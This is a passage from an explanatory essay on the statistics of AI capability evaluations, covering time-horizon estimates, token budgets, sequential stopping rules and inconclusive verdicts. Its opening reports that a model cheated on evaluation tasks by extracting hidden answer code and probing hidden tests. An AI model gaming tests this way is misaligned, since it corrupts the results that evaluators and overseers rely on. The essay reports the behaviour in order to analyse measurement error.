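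In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this way. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to run code that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR's estimate depended on how it counted such attempts.

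| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

If a threshold were a 40-hour working week, the standard method would put the estimate below it and the other two methods would put it above. METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

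More runs of the same tasks would mostly produce more attempts in which the model cheats, and METR would still have to decide how to count them. Discarding such attempts left no data on several of the informative long tasks. Further runs might produce a few honest attempts on those tasks, but if the model cheats mainly when it is stuck, the honest attempts would overstate its ability.

How to score cheating depends partly on what the threshold is for. Finding hidden source code may be evidence of ability if the threshold concerns hacking, but it doesn't show that a model can do AI research. If the threshold's definition leaves this open, someone has to decide what counts, because more data can't resolve it. METR can also repair tasks so that cheating no longer works, as it did for some tasks in its January update.

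The other difficulty is that there are few long tasks. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that only five of the 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, and METR calls measurements above that length unreliable. No task is longer than 30 hours, according to a March post by METR (2026) on its modelling assumptions. The estimates of 71 and over 270 hours are therefore both extrapolations.

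New tasks do reduce this uncertainty. In January METR increased the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon shrank from 110–1,268 minutes to 170–729 minutes, while the estimate moved only from 289 to 320 minutes.

METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Its analysis in the March post suggests that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, and 80% of single human attempts are within a factor of about three. Tasks that look longest are more likely to have overestimated lengths, which inflates the horizons of the best models. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by around 30%, but METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere between zero and 60%. If different people's errors are independent, as METR's model assumes, averaging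 four attempts would bring 80% of the measured lengths within a factor of about 1.7 of the true length.

The choice of curve also affects the estimated horizon. METR refitted the curve for Claude Opus 4.6 as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. That is better than the model actually did, but the fitted curve became steeper, so the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Reasonable alternative curves lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 35%. An evaluator can easily check this source of error, since doing so needs no new runs.

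Although the horizon estimate was unusable, METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on the long-term trend in capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That was sensible, because a different kind of test need not have the error that repeated runs of the first test share, but METR did not produce these scores itself.

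### Compute budgets that are too small

Evaluators usually limit how many tokens an agent may use on a task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports how raising that limit changed results on the institute's narrow cybersecurity tasks. For the most capable models, the estimated task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to 14 hours with 50 million. About 8% of the tasks were solved only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens.

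Newer models gained more from the larger budgets. Among models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If an evaluator keeps the same budget from one generation to the next, the shared error may therefore grow, and a correction based on an older model will be too small.

AISI also found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, so a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed the 32-step network attack described earlier with fewer than 30 million tokens.

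More runs and longer runs draw on the same budget. A budget of five billion tokens allows 2,000 runs of 2.5 million tokens or 100 runs of 50 million. The short runs have a standard error of about 0.011, which would satisfy a rule that stops testing at a chosen precision. But if the lower token limit per run reduces the success rate by 0.10, the estimate is too low by about nine standard errors. The 100 long runs are much more useful, even though their estimate is much less precise.

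The size of the effect varies by subject. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind AISI's results, compared its large budgets with those that published evaluations typically use.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
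| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

AISI's summary gives a gain of about 25% for software tasks, but that gain is measured from a budget of 1 million tokens. The software gains in the table are small because the typical budgets were already large. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

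The improvement also depends partly on the rules of the test. McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit up to 999 answers per attempt and counted the attempt as a success if any answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the model learned whether each answer was right and 8.3 when it did not. The test with feedback is a better match for a hacker, who can usually see whether an attack has worked, than for a user who cannot check the answers.

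An evaluator can look for this error by plotting the score against the number of tokens used. If the curve is still rising at the end of the budget, the score is only a lower bound. McFadyen and colleagues treated a curve as nearly flat if it rose by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. By that standard, all ten models tested on the narrow cybersecurity tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. On a medical benchmark, all six models had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, so a larger budget there would have wasted money.

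### Choosing tasks under a cost limit

A tight budget can also lead an evaluator to leave out the hardest tasks. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) estimates from existing data that the cost of running a task roughly doubles when the time a person needs to do it doubles. Suppose a test has equal numbers of tasks that take a person 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 hours. At that rate, the 64-hour tasks account for about half the total cost, so dropping them is the easiest way to save money. But they are also the tasks most likely to show that a model has crossed a high threshold.

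Bova simulated evaluations held every three months from 2025 to 2030, with AI time horizons doubling about every seven months. A full evaluation covered tasks on which the model's chance of success ranged from 90% to 10%. When the budget was too small, the simulated evaluator dropped the hardest tasks first. The threshold was a time horizon of about two weeks, and Bova compared two ways of detecting that a model had reached it.

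One measure was a weighted score that gave more credit for success at harder levels. Removing the hardest tasks lowered the highest score a model could reach, so the test detected the crossing late and missed it more often as budgets shrank. The other was a fitted curve like METR's, which uses the difficulty of each task to estimate the horizon. It detected the crossing at about the right time even under large budget cuts.

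Bova recommends the curve, but the simulation gave it an advantage because the simulated models followed a curve of exactly the kind the method fits, with the same slope throughout. METR's experience with Claude Opus 4.6 shows how much an estimate can change when the true shape is unknown and there are few long tasks. The curve is still better than a score whose maximum falls when tasks are removed, but an evaluator who relies on it should widen her guard band to allow for the extrapolation.

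She also needs to keep some tasks harder than current AI models can manage. An earlier mathematical model, in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024), estimated how dangerous a system is from the most dangerous ability that any test had detected. Such an estimate can be too low but never too high. The paper recommends dividing investment between tests near the estimated frontier and tests for more severe dangers, which limits how long a crossing can go unnoticed. For METR, this would mean adding tasks that take several weeks before AI models can complete them, and paying people to spend weeks on the baselines.

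## When to stop testing

In the earlier calculations, the evaluator committed to a whole batch of runs before seeing any results. She can instead look at the results as they arrive and decide after each run or batch whether to clear the model, restrict it or continue testing. A stopping rule specifies when to stop. With a good rule, she needs few runs for easy cases and can spend more of her budget on models near the threshold.

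### Wald's sequential test

The best-known rule is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald designed in April 1943, according to *Testing randomness* (2019). It decides between two exact values of θ. Suppose the evaluator picks 0.40, which is comfortably below the threshold of 0.50, and 0.60, which is clearly above it. After each run she calculates the likelihood ratio:

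likelihood ratio = (probability of the results so far if θ = 0.60) / (probability of the results so far if θ = 0.40).

Each success multiplies the ratio by 0.60/0.40, or 1.5, and each failure multiplies it by 0.40/0.60, or about 0.67. She continues while the ratio stays between two boundaries. Let α be the chance of a false alarm that she will accept for a model at 0.40, and β the chance of a false clearance that she will accept for a model at 0.60. Wald's boundaries are:

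restrict when the ratio is at least (1 − β)/α

clear when the ratio is at most β/(1 − α).

If she accepts a 5% chance of each error, the boundaries are 19 and 1/19, or about 0.053. Suppose the model fails its first two runs, passes the third and fails the next seven. The ratio falls to 0.44 after two runs, rises to 0.67 after the success and then drops with each failure. After nine runs it is 0.059, just above the lower boundary. The tenth run brings it down to 0.039, so she stops and clears the model.

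A success and a failure cancel out, so she only has to track the difference between the two counts. *A Simple Geometric Proof of the Optimality of the Sequential Probability Ratio* (Pabbaraju, Valiant and Verma, 2025) describes the test in this form for a coin with one of two known biases. She stops when either count is 8 ahead of the other. If θ is 0.40 or 0.60, this takes 37 runs on average, whereas a fixed-size test with the same error rates needs about 77. The actual error rate is 3.8% instead of 5% because the last run usually takes the ratio past the boundary.

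The boundaries don't have to be symmetrical. An evaluator who accepts a 10% chance of a false alarm but only a 1% chance of a false clearance would restrict the model once successes outnumbered failures by 6, and clear it only once failures outnumbered successes by 12.

Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with error rates at least as low needs fewer runs on average, whichever of the two values of θ is true. *Optimal Group-Sequential Tests with Groups of Random Size* (2021) extends this result to observations that arrive in groups of random size, if the group sizes all follow the same distribution. This is useful for AI evaluations, which often do many runs in parallel.

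Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026) calculated in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests* that Wald's test reduces the average number of runs by between 36% and 75% when its two error rates are equal. They used a continuous approximation to testing one run at a time. The saving is 51% when both error rates are 5% and 58% when both are 1%, but it approaches 75% so slowly as the error rates fall that a 70% saving would require rates of about 2 in 10 million.

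The saving is smaller when the two error rates differ, and it can almost disappear when both are very small and very unequal. An evaluator worried about catastrophe might accept a 5% chance of a false alarm but only a one-in-a-million chance of a false clearance. The formulas of Doerks and colleagues imply that she would save about 37% of the runs needed to clear a model at the lower value.

Wald and Wolfowitz's result applies only to the two values of θ in the test. If θ is 0.52, the model needs the full safeguards, but the rule with a lead of 8 clears it 35% of the time. The evaluator can fix this by testing 0.40 against 0.50 instead, so that the limit on false clearances covers a model exactly at the threshold. She would then need roughly four times as many runs, because the two values are half as far apart.

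The test can also be slow when θ lies between the two values. If those values are 0.40 and 0.60 and the error rates are 0.1%, she needs a lead of 18. A model at 0.50 then takes 324 runs on average, while a fixed test with similar error rates takes about 250. *Optimal sequential procedures with Bayes decision rules* (2008) explains that statisticians treat finding a test that is fast in this middle region as a separate problem, named after Kiefer and Weiss.

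### Working backwards from the last run

Wald and Wolfowitz reached their result through a Bayesian argument. They showed that, for suitable weights, the test minimises a weighted sum of the two error probabilities and the two average numbers of runs (*Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger*, 2026). Any pair of boundaries is therefore best for some set of weights. Finding the best boundaries for given weights is harder, and Pabbaraju and colleagues note that people often settle for approximations.

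The evaluator in the running example starts from the costs. She also considers every value of θ between 0 and 1, not just two. She can find her boundaries by backward induction, which starts from the last run she could make and works back to the present:

1. Choose a maximum number of runs. Once she reaches it, she can only clear or restrict. For each possible number of successes, record the smaller of the two expected losses.
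2. Go back one run. For each possible number of successes, calculate the expected loss of continuing. This is the price of a run plus the average of the two losses recorded in the previous step, weighted by the probability that the run succeeds or fails.
3. Compare that figure with the expected losses of clearing and restricting now. Record the smallest of the three and the choice that produces it.
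4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the current number of runs.

After s successes in n runs, a uniform prior gives the next run a success probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2). A maximum of 1,000 runs gives about half a million combinations of runs and successes, which a computer can work through quickly.

The result is a table that gives the action to take after every possible count. Its boundaries change as testing proceeds, unlike Wald's, which stay fixed. They change because one more run moves the probability less when there are already many, and because fewer runs remain in which the verdict could change.

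### Looking only one run ahead

Testing can end too early if evaluators ask after each run whether one more would be worthwhile and stop as soon as it wouldn't be.

Suppose a model has succeeded in 2 of 10 runs, with T at 0.50, λ at 9 and a uniform prior. The probability that it is at or above the threshold is 0.033, so the evaluator would clear it. If the next run fails, the probability drops to 0.019; if it succeeds, the probability rises to 0.073, which is still below the break-even value of 0.10. She would clear the model either way, so one more run would not reduce her expected loss.

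If two more runs both succeed, the probability rises to 0.133 and she should restrict the model, which reduces her expected loss by 0.33, from 1.20 to 0.87. The chance that both succeed is about 0.077, so the two runs are worth 0.33 × 0.077, or about 0.026. Ten more runs are worth about 0.11.

Backward induction avoids the mistake. Suppose that the loss from each run is 0.01 times the loss from a false alarm, and that she can do at most four more runs. The table shows the best choice for every number of successes she could reach.

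| Runs so far | Clear | Continue | Restrict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | – | 2 successes | – |
| 11 | 2 successes | 3 successes | – |
| 12 | – | 3 or 4 successes | – |
| 13 | 3 successes | 4 successes | 5 successes |
| 14 | 4 successes | – | 5 successes |

After 4 successes in 13 runs, for example, clearing the model has an expected loss of 0.81 and restricting it has one of 0.91. The one remaining run has a one-in-three chance of success. She would restrict the model after a success, with an expected loss of 0.85, and clear it after a failure, with an expected loss of 0.53. The weighted average of these two losses, plus the loss assigned to the run itself, is 0.65. This is less than 0.81, so she should continue testing.

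Under this plan, she makes only 1.6 further runs on average, because the first one fails three times in four and she then stops. The plan reduces her expected loss by 0.048 at a cost of 0.016, for a net gain of 0.032. If she had to commit to all four runs in advance, the net gain would be 0.016. If she had considered only the next run, she would have stopped at once and gained nothing.

The shortcut may have affected a recent study of activity recognition, which uses phone sensors to work out what somebody is doing. *HB-PVI* (Olayinka, 2026) examines whether to adapt a model trained on many people to each of 47 participants. Adaptation used up to ten labels, which are records of what the participant was really doing at a given moment. The policy bought the next label only if its expected value of sample information (EVSI) exceeded its price. In the main setting, the EVSI was exactly zero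 at every point for every participant, so the policy bought no labels. Across 216 combinations of prices and requirements, it was above zero in 72 of 10,152 decisions, all for the same participant.

One would expect a one-step calculation to give a value of exactly zero here, even if several labels together were useful. Olayinka allowed an adaptation only if it had at least a 90% probability of a worthwhile improvement and at most a 10% probability of doing harm. A single label will seldom be enough for an adaptation to meet both requirements. The paper lists evaluating only the next label as a limitation and does not report a longer look-ahead.

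The decision to buy no labels was probably right for most participants anyway. With ten labels, the best method improved accuracy by only 0.002 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the labels cost the equivalent of 0.010. But about one participant in ten improved by more than 0.01 with that method. The study cannot rule out that planning several labels ahead would have made it worthwhile to search for these participants.

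### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

In August 2026, AISI released optstop, a free software package that stops an evaluation early. AISI's *Optimal stopping* explains that the motive was to avoid using a fixed number of runs, which wastes computing power on results that are already precise and may run out before the harder cases are settled. Some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens.

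The package estimates a success rate and its credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) sets out two rules for stopping. The main rule, precision, ends testing when the interval is narrower than a width the user has chosen. A width of 0.05, for example, means that the true rate has a 97% probability, by default, of being within 2.5 percentage points of the estimate. The other rule, stabilisation, is for results that may never become that precise. The package fits a line to the recent widths and stops testing when the line is almost flat, since more runs would then add little. If neither rule is met, the evaluation continues to its planned end.

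Under these rules, Optstop can stop repeating a single task once its result is precise enough, and it can stop a whole group of tasks once their average is precise enough. Users can try Optstop on finished data, or in a "shadow mode" that completes every run and only records where testing would have stopped.

Early stopping is riskiest when a model rarely succeeds, because a single success may be what the evaluator is looking for. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, and requires a line five times flatter before classifying the result as stable.

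Pilditch checked this safeguard on artificial data with a success rate of about 0.65%. Without the safeguard, testing stopped after 120 of 2,000 runs with an estimate of 2.7%, about four times the true rate, while with it testing continued to 910 runs and the estimate was 0.8%. But this check applied the safeguard to any estimate below 10%, and the default cutoff is 1%. Since the early estimate of 2.7% is above 1%, the default might not have prevented this mistake.

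The main test covered nine settings, each pairing one of three kinds of score (pass or fail, a grade from 0 to 10, or a continuous score) with low, medium or high performance. Nearly all had 2,000 planned runs (200 tasks, each repeated ten times). Pilditch completed every run in shadow mode and compared the full score with the score at the point where optstop would have stopped.

| Kind of score | Runs saved | Average difference from the full score |
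|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 59% to 84% | 0.006 |
| Grade from 0 to 10 | 57% to 92% | 0.001 |
| Continuous | 93% to 97% | 0.011 |

Across all nine settings, optstop would have saved between 57% and 97% of the runs. The mean difference from the full run was 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the largest was 0.022. In a stricter task-by-task comparison, six settings were equivalent to the full run and three were undecided, though the pooled average effect across all nine was close to zero.

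These results are encouraging, but they do not test every part of the package. The lowest success rate was about 5%, so the safeguard for rare successes was never used. The stabilisation rule, at its default values, would not have stopped testing in any setting. The design was also generous, with ten repetitions of every task, so there were many repetitions to cut. When most tasks give the same result every time, as Zhou and colleagues found for programming problems, an evaluator could avoid many of the same runs by planning fewer repetitions.

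Agreement with the full run is also an easier standard to meet than agreement with the truth. In a separate simulation where Pilditch knew the true rates, intervals that should have contained the truth 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. The main cause appears to be that the intervals leave out the error from the choice of tasks. At the simulation's settings, that error adds as much variance as random variation between runs, so omitting it would by itself reduce coverage from 94% to about 82%. An evaluator who took her guard band from such an interval would need to widen it by about 40%.

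### Precision compared with a verdict

Optstop is designed to produce a good estimate and backward induction a good verdict, so they can require very different numbers of runs. Suppose that every run uses a new task, T is 0.50 and λ is 9. For a model that scores 0.20, reaching an interval of width 0.05 takes about 1,200 runs. But after only 8 successes in 40 runs, the value of perfect information is about 0.0005. That is less than the 0.001 price of a single run, so an evaluator who only needed a verdict would have stopped by then. The other 1,160 runs would together cost more than a false alarm and almost certainly not change the verdict.

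Near the threshold, testing can end too soon under the precision rule. For a model that scores 0.49, the interval reaches the same width after about 1,900 runs. The probability that the model is at or above T is then 0.19, so the evaluator has to restrict it, even though there is an 81% chance that this is a false alarm. Another 1,900 runs would be worth about 0.32. If runs cost 0.0001 each, she should do them, but the test has already ended under the precision rule.

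Aiming for precision, though, does not require the user to set T or λ, so disagreement about either does not delay the evaluation. A precise score can also be used later to compare models, follow a trend, or check a different threshold that a regulator adopts. A score of 8 in 40 is enough for a verdict at T = 0.50, but its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.10 to 0.35, which is too wide for most of these uses.

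Stopping as soon as the verdict is clear can also distort the raw score. In the worked run of Wald's test, the evaluator cleared the model with 1 success in 10, even though a model at 0.40 could have produced that result. Scores from tests that stop early on a run of failures will tend to be too low, and anyone who later averages them without allowing for the stopping rule will underestimate the models.

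An evaluator who needs both a verdict and a precise estimate can apply the decision rule first, then keep testing until the interval reaches the desired width, if the estimate's other uses justify the extra runs. If she uses optstop for a threshold decision, she should at least check whether more runs could change the verdict before accepting its signal to stop.

### Stopping on a wanted result

A tester who looks at results as they arrive can stop when she likes them. Suppose a developer wants to clear a model that is exactly at the threshold, and uses the guard band of 1.28 standard errors. With 100 runs, the chance of clearing the model is about 10%. If the score is too high, the developer does another 100 runs and recalculates the guard band for all 200. The chance that the model passes at either check is about 14%. With no limit on further runs, the chance approaches 100%, because random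 variation will eventually push the score 1.28 standard errors below the threshold.

Statisticians call this optional stopping. Classical tests assume a sample size fixed in advance, so looking at the data along the way invalidates their error guarantees (Holmes and Walker, 2026, *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*).

Many Bayesians reply that the stopping rule does not change what the data show. The probability of a particular sequence of 45 successes and 55 failures is θ⁴⁵(1 − θ)⁵⁵, whether the evaluator planned 100 runs or stopped because she was tired or liked the score. The posterior depends only on the prior and this likelihood, so the probability that the model is at or above the threshold is 0.16 in every case. Pilditch cites this argument, known as the stopping rule principle, as a main reason for using Bayesian methods in optstop. He adds that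 it covers the package's estimates for groups but does not strictly cover those for single tasks, because their prior changes with the data.

Both calculations are correct. The classical one concerns a model exactly at the threshold, while the Bayesian one averages over all the models that the prior allows. If the uniform prior is right, half the models are at or above 0.50, but hardly any of them are close enough to it for a persistent tester to eventually clear. For a model drawn at random from that upper half, she has at most a one in nine chance of ever getting the probability down to 0.10, however long she continues. Of all the models she clears at 0.10 or below, on average no more than a tenth will be at or above the threshold.

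So the dispute is about whether the prior is right. A line of models that improves in small steps will produce more models close to the threshold than a uniform prior assumes, and a persistent tester can get those models cleared. An outsider who does not trust the developer's prior therefore has good reason to ask how often the procedure would clear a model at T.

The Bayesian argument allows the tester to choose when to stop, but it also requires them to report every run. If a developer repeats an evaluation with five different prompts and publishes only the lowest score, the published likelihood is wrong, and so is any posterior based on it.

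### Error limits that hold whenever testing stops

One remedy is a confidence sequence, which gives a new interval after every run. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing θ at one sample size chosen in advance. A 95% confidence sequence has a 95% chance that all its intervals contain θ, so the guarantee holds whenever the tester stops. Statisticians call such methods anytime-valid.

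*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a confidence sequence to decide whether a language model breaks a rule more often than some limit. After n runs, the interval extends either side of the score by

r = √( ln(2 log₂(2n)/δ) / (2n) ),

where δ is the permitted chance that any interval in the sequence misses the true value. Applied to a capability threshold, the rule would be to clear the model once s + r is below T, restrict it once s − r is above T, and otherwise continue. (Strictly, r shrinks slightly too fast for the guarantee to hold for ever, but the failure would matter only after far more runs than anyone could afford.)

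This protection requires many more runs. With δ at 0.05 and 100 runs, r is 0.169, compared with 0.098 for an ordinary 95% interval. If the score stayed at 0.45, the evaluator would need about 1,220 runs to clear the model with the confidence sequence, about 380 with the ordinary interval, and about 160 with the guard band for λ = 9.

Other anytime-valid methods treat a test as a series of bets. The tester starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets on each run that the model will fail, at odds that would be fair if θ were exactly T. If θ is at or above T, she cannot expect to make a profit, and her chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. She can therefore clear the model as soon as she reaches 20 units, with at most a 5% chance of doing so wrongly. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses such tests to evaluate language models.

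Holmes and Walker start instead from an ordinary test with a planned sample size. After each result, the tester calculates the probability that the full test will reject its hypothesis, assuming the hypothesis is true. She stops early once this probability passes a set level. If the level is 0.90 and the planned test has an error rate of 4.5%, the chance of ever stopping wrongly is at most 0.045/0.90, or 5%. An evaluator who has already planned 400 runs could use this method without redesigning her test.

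Researchers already use such rules to decide how many answers to draw from a language model before trusting the most common one. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) reports that Wald's test works well in practice for this task but that its error guarantee does not hold, and proposes an anytime-valid rule instead. In *CITE*, Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026) developed a rule that limits the chance of wrongly certifying an answer as the model's most common one, however the user decides when to stop. They stress that the most common answer may still be incorrect. The same caution applies to capability tests, because an anytime-valid interval accounts for chance at every stopping point but not for shared error.

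Another remedy is to fix the stopping rule before testing and publish it, which widens the guard band much less than a confidence sequence does. If the evaluator commits to checking the score after 100 runs and again after 200, she can calculate the chance that a model at T passes at least one check. To keep that chance at 10%, she needs a guard band of about 1.53 standard errors at both checks instead of 1.28. This lowers the acceptance limits from about 0.436 and 0.455 to about 0.424 and 0.446. The 10% limit no longer holds if she adds a third check because the second was disappointing.

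The evaluator can publish a table from backward induction in the same way. Given her prior and costs, the table needs no correction for repeated looks at the data. Outsiders who reject her prior can simulate the table for any θ that worries them, including one exactly at the threshold, and object before the first run if it would clear a model with that θ too often. The evaluator should also publish the maximum number of runs and what she will do if she reaches it without a verdict.

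## The inconclusive verdict as a third action

An evaluator who reaches her maximum number of runs can always choose whichever verdict, clearing or restricting, has the lower expected loss. She may also be able to declare the result inconclusive and gather more evidence before she decides. Deferring has an expected loss too, so she can compare all three options on that basis.

### What counts as inconclusive

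An inconclusive verdict requires the evaluator to set a range of probabilities and a next step before testing. She declares the verdict when a valid test leaves the probability that the model is at or above the threshold inside that range, and declaring it triggers the next step. Other situations can leave a model neither cleared nor restricted, but they call for different responses.

| Situation | What the evaluator has | What she should do |
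|---|---|---|
| Failed test | No usable score, for example because the software crashed | Run the test again |
| Invalid test | A score that does not reflect the capability | Repair the test first |
| Inconclusive verdict | A valid score, with a probability inside the stated range | Take the stated next step |
| Refusal to decide | Perhaps a valid score, but no stated range or next step | Apply a decision rule to the evidence she has |

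Medical researchers make similar distinctions. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* separates missing results, which nobody recorded, from uninterpretable ones, such as a scan too blurred to read. An intermediate result is valid but lies between clearly positive and clearly negative. It is also indeterminate if it leaves the probability of disease unchanged. In the running example, 45 successes in 100 runs is intermediate but not indeterminate, because it lowered the probability from 0.50 to 0.16. Under the uniform prior, 50 successes would have been indeterminate.

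*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a machine-learning system to decline to answer. The case may be close to the boundary between two categories (ambiguity rejection) or unlike anything the system learned from (novelty rejection). An inconclusive verdict resembles ambiguity rejection. METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol is closer to novelty rejection, because the test could not properly score some of the model's behaviour and the estimate depended on how METR counted cheating. The result was therefore nearer to invalid than to inconclusive.

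### Chow's rule with unequal costs

The standard rule for deferring comes from pattern recognition. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow worked out when a system that sorts items into categories should abstain, and how its error rate falls as it abstains more often. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* describes the version in which each abstention carries a fixed loss, and the system should abstain when the expected loss of its best answer is higher than that.

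Let d be the fixed cost of deferring, in units of one false alarm. The evaluator now has three expected losses to compare:

expected loss of clearing = pλ

expected loss of restricting = 1 − p

expected loss of deferring = d.

Deferring beats clearing when p is above d/λ, and it beats restricting when p is below 1 − d. With λ = 9, she should therefore defer when

d/9 < p < 1 − d.

This range exists only if d/9 is less than 1 − d, which requires d to be under 0.9. At the break-even probability of 0.10, clearing and restricting both have an expected loss of 0.9. At any other probability, the better of the two has a lower expected loss, so deferring never reduces her expected loss if d is above 0.9.

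Suppose d, the expected loss from deferring, is 0.3. She should then defer when p is between 0.033 and 0.70, which with 100 runs means 41 to 52 successes. After 45 successes, the expected loss is 1.44 for clearing, 0.84 for restricting and 0.30 for deferring, so the result is inconclusive.

| Cost of deferring (d) | Probabilities at which to defer | Scores at which to defer, 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
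| 0.1 | 0.011 to 0.90 | 0.386 to 0.564 |
| 0.3 | 0.033 to 0.70 | 0.408 to 0.526 |
| 0.5 | 0.056 to 0.50 | 0.420 to 0.500 |
| 0.8 | 0.089 to 0.20 | 0.433 to 0.458 |
| 0.9 or more | none | none |

The zone always surrounds the acceptance limit of 0.436, but it includes the threshold only if d, the loss from deferring, is under 0.5. If the loss is greater than that, the evaluator should restrict a model that scores 0.50, even though she cannot tell which side of the threshold it is on.

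An inconclusive zone can include many cases. In *The Clinical Relevance of Methods for Handling Inconclusive Medical Test Results*, Landsheer (2018) compares three ways of defining such a zone for medical tests and warns that two of them can exclude large groups of patients in return for high certainty about the rest. In the running example with d = 0.3, a model has only a 12% chance of landing in the zone under the uniform prior. But a model with a true success rate of 0.45 lands there about 75% of the time, and one exactly at the threshold about 66%. A developer whose models improve in small steps should therefore expect inconclusive results to be common for a while.

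Chow's rule also needs accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate cutoff for each category, which gave better results on satellite and aerial images. The capability evaluator can account directly for one known source of error, the shared error of 0.05 used earlier, which widens the inconclusive zone for d = 0.3 to scores from about 0.37 to 0.54. If she ignored that error, she would clear a model with 39 successes when she should defer.

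The loss from deferring may also depend on the model's true capability. If people use the model freely during the wait, deferring does more harm when the model is above the threshold than below it. Yao's three-way decision model allows for this by giving accept, defer and reject a separate loss in each state. *CATWAY* (2026) applies it to a robot guided by a language model. Suppose the loss from deferring is 0.3 if the capability evaluator's model is below the threshold but 1.2 if it is at or above. She should then defer only when p is between 0.037 and 0.37, and restrict a model that scores above about 0.48. Safeguards during the wait would reduce the 1.2 loss and so widen the deferral range again.

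*CATWAY* separates the probability estimate from the loss matrix, so an operator can change the losses without refitting anything. An evaluator can give outsiders the same freedom by publishing p with her verdict. A regulator who thinks λ should be 19 can then work out what the verdict would have been.

### What a further test can still achieve

The fixed d hides an assumption that deferring is equally useful at every score. When the next step is more testing, its cost has several parts:

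d = cost of the runs + cost of waiting + expected loss remaining after the test.

After 45 successes, 100 further runs add 0.10 to the loss and the remaining loss is 0.84 − 0.37 = 0.47, so d is 0.57 before any loss from waiting. With 200 further runs, d is about 0.55. The figure of 0.3 was therefore too optimistic for this evaluator, although deferring is still better than restricting, which has an expected loss of 0.84.

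Doctors face the same calculation when they can treat a patient, send the patient home or order a test first. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), by Pauker and Kassirer, derived two threshold probabilities. The doctor should neither test nor treat when the probability of disease is below the "testing" threshold, and should treat without testing when it is above the "test-treatment" threshold. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* describes how a new test splits one decision threshold into two. Malaria can kill a young child and treatment is fairly cheap, so fever alone justifies treatment where the disease is common and no test is available. With a rapid test, the doctor can test first when the probability is between the two thresholds.

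*Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* gives formulas for both thresholds. To translate them into the terms of an AI evaluation, let h be the chance that the further test flags a model that is at or above T, f the chance that it flags a model below T, and c the cost of the test, including the wait. If the evaluator will restrict a flagged model and clear any other, her expected loss from testing is

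c + pλ(1 − h) + (1 − p)f.

Setting this equal to pλ gives the lower end of the zone, and setting it equal to 1 − p gives the upper end:

lower end = (c + f) / (λh + f)

upper end = (1 − f − c) / (1 − f + λ(1 − h)).

With λ = 9 and c = 0.1, the zone depends on the quality of the test as follows.

| Further test | Flags a model at or above T (h) | Flags a model below T (f) | Probabilities at which to test |
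|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | 0 | 0.011 to 0.90 |
| Good | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.044 to 0.68 |
| Mediocre | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.059 to 0.33 |
| Coin toss | 0.50 | 0.50 | none |

A perfect test removes all uncertainty, so the zone is the same as under Chow's rule with d = 0.1. Testing adds the same loss in every row, but the zone shrinks and eventually disappears as the test gets worse.

A single h and f are a simplification for capability tests, because a model far above the threshold is easier to detect than one slightly above it. For the running example, the evaluator can use the expected value of sample information (EVSI) instead and defer whenever it exceeds the cost of the runs and the wait. If the next step is a batch of 100 further runs at 0.001 each, she should defer after these results from the first 100:

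| Cost of waiting | Successes at which to defer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 41 to 48 |
| 0.1 | 42 to 46 |
| 0.2 | 43 to 45 |
| 0.4 | none |

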